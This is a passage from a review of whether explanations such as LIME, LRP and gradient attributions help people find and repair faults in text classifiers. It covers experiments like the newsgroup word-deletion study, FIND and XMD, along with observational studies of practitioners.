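A developer can also search for bad labels without starting from a particular error, by ranking training examples by how much they raise the loss on a trusted set of texts. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) tests such rankings by flipping 20% of the labels in the training data of RoBERTa classifiers and checking whether the flipped examples rank above the clean ones. A team could run this test on its own data before paying annotators to review the top of the list.

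## Do explanations help people find and repair faults?

Several experiments show that people can improve a text classifier after seeing explanations of it, but the best results come from experiments that involved obvious shortcuts, older types of classifier or simulated feedback. There is less evidence that explanations help practitioners with subtle faults in transformers, and in one experiment people's feedback made the fault worse.

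### The debugging loop

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe explanation-based debugging as a loop in which the developer explains the classifier, a person gives feedback on the explanation, and the developer uses the feedback to update the classifier. The person may be the developer, an expert such as a doctor, or an end user. They usually mark words as relevant or irrelevant, but in some systems they give feedback on training labels, rules or features inside the network.

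Suppose a person marks "gg" as irrelevant to toxicity. The developer can then act on this in three ways:

| What the developer updates | What happens to "gg" | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Its weight goes down directly | The classifier needs a weight that belongs to "gg" |
| Training data | It disappears from the training comments, or new harmless comments contain it | The developer has to retrain |
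| Training objective | The classifier pays a penalty for giving it a high attribution | The result depends on the attribution method |

Changing a parameter is fastest, but a transformer has no single weight for "gg". Changing the data works for any classifier that the developer can retrain.

A repair can also fix one prediction and spoil others. If a person marks "sick" as irrelevant because of the football comment, the classifier may start to miss "you make me sick". The developer therefore needs to measure performance on separate texts after every round.

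Only two of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed in 2021 debugged pretrained transformers, and four simulated human feedback.

### Deleting words

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known repair experiment in 2016, on the newsgroup classifier that LIME had shown to rely on message headers. To test this support vector machine on other texts, they collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism. It labelled 94.0% of the newsgroup test posts correctly but only 57.3% of the web pages. The researchers then removed many misleading words by hand and trained a second version, which scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who compared only the newsgroup scores would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

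The participants were crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. When they compared LIME explanations from the two classifiers, most could tell which would work better on new texts.

Other workers then tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each person's marked words from the training data and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. Five new people reviewed each of these, and five more reviewed each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose with each round. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took less than 11 minutes of human work.

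The choice of posts made a difference. Instead of showing random posts, the researchers could use a method called submodular pick, which looks for a small set of explanations that covers many important words. It first computes the importance of each word j across all the explanations:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the score of word j in the explanation of text i. The value of a set of texts is the total importance of the words in their explanations, counting each word once. The method keeps adding the text that raises this total most. If the explanations of two texts highlight "Posting" and "Host" and the explanation of a third highlights a poster's name, the method shows one of the first two texts and then the third. Workers who saw posts chosen this way removed about 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 for workers who saw random posts, and their classifiers did better on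 the web pages.

Both groups saw LIME explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much LIME contributed. Workers might have done nearly as well with a plain list of the words most strongly associated with each class, which would also have included "Posting".

A smaller experiment tested whether explanations help people notice a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The students answered the same questions twice, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change.

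### Disabling features

A person can also review what a network has learned instead of individual predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, did this with small convolutional networks that had 30 features each. Every feature responded to patterns of two to four words. The researchers used LRP to find the patterns that activated each feature most, and displayed them as a word cloud. Ten crowd workers then said which class the cloud fitted. If the majority didn't choose the class that the network used the feature for, the researchers disabled the feature:

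p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

The vector f contains the 30 feature values, and W and b are the final layer's learned weights and biases. Q is a matrix of ones, with zeros for the disabled features, and ⊙ multiplies W and Q element by element. The researchers then retrained only the final layer.

On the newsgroup task, many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. The workers' answers led to about 14 of the 30 features being disabled. Macro F1 then rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion. It fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts, which is unsurprising because shortcuts such as these names helped there.

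When the fault was less obvious, the gain was smaller than in the newsgroup case. A classifier trained on clothing reviews had a feature for phrases like "my 3 year old", because parents often write that their child loves a product. Disabling this and five other features improved average performance on reviews of music, other products and restaurants.

The method will be harder to use on transformers. BERT-base has 768 features before its final layer, and one feature may respond to several patterns, some useful and some harmful. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads instead. This kind of repair later worked on planted actors' names in GPT-2. Their results were less promising on recurrent networks than on convolutional ones, possibly because the word clouds didn't represent the recurrent networks' features accurately.

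### Penalising attributions

Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022), in *XMD*, applied the loop to a transformer, BigBird. Their tool computes gradient-based attributions and lets a user click on words to add or remove, either in one text or in every text that contains the word. It then retrains the classifier with a second term in the loss:

L = L_task + L_ER

The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises the distance between a word's attribution and its target, which is 0 for a word the user removed and 1 for a word the user added. If "muslims" has an attribution of 0.6 in a hate-speech classifier and the user removes it, the squared error is 0.36, which retraining reduces.

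The researchers trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and tested it on four datasets. These are its accuracies in percent:

| Test data | Before | Squared-error penalty | Absolute-error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews like the training data | 93.4 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| Amazon product reviews | 89.1 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.4 |
| Film reviews from another dataset | 82.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |

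The largest gain is 12.5 points, or 15% of the original score, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 18%. The feedback came from an existing dataset in which people had marked the words that justified each label. Nobody used XMD to produce these results, so the table shows the gains possible with careful feedback rather than those XMD's users would get.

The results for hate speech were mixed. The simulated user removed words for social groups, such as "black" and "muslims". The researchers tried six versions of the penalty on three datasets that the classifier had not trained on. Accuracy rose in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell in eight, and no version improved accuracy on all three datasets. The false-positive rate on harmless comments that mention these groups would be a more direct measure of whether the repair had worked than overall accuracy.

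A developer who uses this kind of repair shouldn't count a cleaner explanation as evidence of success, because the training directly rewards it. Replacing "muslims" with another group in some test comments would be a more independent check.

### What practitioners do with explanations

Three studies at Delft University of Technology observed professionals who build or study models. None measured a completed repair, but they show where the process of finding and repairing faults can fail.

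Most practitioners can find some of a model's faults when they are given explanations. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 practitioners an image classifier for bird species with deliberate faults, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them. The participants could look at heat maps, lists of the features the model used, and a confusion matrix. Two-thirds of them identified bugs. The average was 3.5 bugs, where a bug counted fully only if the participant also proposed a suitable correction. This average may be slightly high, since the researchers excluded from their plots three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs. The study also had no comparison group working on the same faults without explanations.

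Participants focused on classes with many errors and often forgot that a classifier can be accurate for a bad reason. They tended to find such faults by accident or after a hint from the researchers.

A developer can understand a model better and still not know what to change. *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist* (Nelen, 2024) describes a tool that showed a language model's uncertainty, token attributions and contrastive explanations. Nelen tested it with nine data scientists at one company. They said the explanations helped them understand the model, and eight of the nine considered the tool helpful for error analysis, but Nelen concluded that the explanations did not make error analysis actionable.

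That conclusion seems reasonable, but the study is not a strong test of it. Participants judged whether a model was fair and did not try to fix errors. They also rated the explanations poorly at showing how accurate the model was, which an explanation of a single output can't be expected to do.

Practitioners may also struggle to interpret what a tool shows them. In *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) observed eight practitioners investigating models that summarised or simplified scientific papers. Their toolkit offered SHAP, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP alongside benchmarks and quality scores. None relied on a single signal. They read outputs, checked scores and compared runs, and some then used an explanation to test a suspicion. One said SHAP had helped confirm that the model wasn't working well.

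Six of the eight participants needed outside help to interpret an unfamiliar method or score. Even when they learned what it measured, they often didn't know what to do with the result. Most of the examples Beekman quotes are about quality scores, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from attributions. The participants also had no training and only about 30 minutes with the toolkit, so regular users would probably have less trouble.

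#### Language models as readers

One of Beekman's participants wanted to paste the scores into a language model and ask what they meant. A language model could also take over the person's role by reading thousands of explanations and marking suspicious words. In UNMASK, language models already propose shortcuts and write the edits that test them, but they work from training texts instead of explanations.

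A language model could read far more explanations than a person could. But it would also have to judge whether a highlighted word sounds like a good reason for the label, so it might accept the same plausible but faulty reasons that people accept. A developer could test this by planting a shortcut made of ordinary, relevant-sounding words and checking whether the language model flags it.

### When a plausible explanation misleads

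*FIND* reports the clearest measured harm. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks to detect abusive language on a dataset that leads classifiers to flag harmless texts about women. They asked crowd workers to review the word clouds and told them not to treat gender words as a sign of either class. The researchers used the workers' answers to disable an average of 12 of the 30 features. Gender bias then increased on texts from the same dataset and on a second dataset.

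Many of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. Workers could reasonably judge these features relevant to abuse. Retraining the final layer may then have given these features more influence, because fewer others were left.

A single annotator later disabled every feature that involved gender words, even those that also detected abuse. This removed 18 of the 30 features. Bias fell on three of the four measures, but macro F1 dropped by 4% on the first dataset and 1% on the second.

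The same procedure had worked much better on short biographies of surgeons and nurses, where the crowd's feedback lowered a measure of the gender gap in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163 and the corresponding measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. The method can therefore reduce gender bias, but a developer can't assume that sensible feedback will do so.

The workers in the abuse experiment had to decide whether a phrase was relevant. To find the fault, they would have needed to know whether the feature also responded to harmless phrases about women. A word cloud of the strongest patterns probably wouldn't show this, but running the network on "these girls are great" would help.

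People can also draw a false conclusion from an accurate explanation. Some participants observed by Balayn and colleagues assumed that if the classifier had labelled an image correctly, the features in its heat map must be good. They treated different features in misclassified images as the fault. In text, this mistake would lead a developer to trust "gg" because it appears in the explanations of many correctly flagged comments. Other participants formed a theory from a few images and did not check it further. One decided that the classifier relied too much on colour for most species, found images that seemed to fit, and stopped looking for other bugs.

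Explanations can also affect how much people trust a model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe work by Stumpf and colleagues (2016) in which more detailed explanations led users to agree with wrong predictions, and a study by Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) in which explanations of poor models reduced trust. These findings are compatible if people respond mainly to how sensible an explanation looks. People would then distrust a classifier that calls an animal a wolf because of snow, which is an odd reason. They would trust one that calls a comment abusive because of an insult, which is a sensible reason, even when the classifier is also reacting to "girls".

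### Which kind of explanation leads to better repairs?

None of these experiments compares the repairs that result from model-agnostic and model-specific explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study of which update technique suits which task or type of model. A year later, *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) found almost no comparisons between types of human explanation or between ways of using them in training.

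The two newsgroup experiments offer the closest available comparison of model-agnostic and model-specific explanations. The word-deletion experiment used LIME, which needs only the model's outputs, while *FIND* used LRP and the network's own features. But the convolutional network had a macro F1 of 0.731 on web pages before any repair, whereas the support vector machine reached an accuracy of only 69.0% even after the researchers cleaned its data by hand. Differences in the final scores would therefore reflect the classifiers more than the explanations. The experiments also used different kinds of feedback and model updates.

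A fair test would use one classifier with one known fault, a learned shortcut, and give every reviewer the same amount of time. Some reviewers would see LIME or SHAP scores, some would see gradient or LRP scores, and a control group would see only the texts and their labels. The researchers would apply everyone's feedback in the same way, for example by deleting the words reviewers marked and retraining, then measure accuracy on texts where the shortcut no longer helps.

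The time limit matters because feedback is slow to give. In an experiment by Zaidan and colleagues (2007) that Hartmann and Sonntag cite, annotators took twice as long when they marked the relevant words as well as the label. The control group could therefore label about twice as many new texts in the same time, and the explanations would have to produce a better classifier than those extra labels did.
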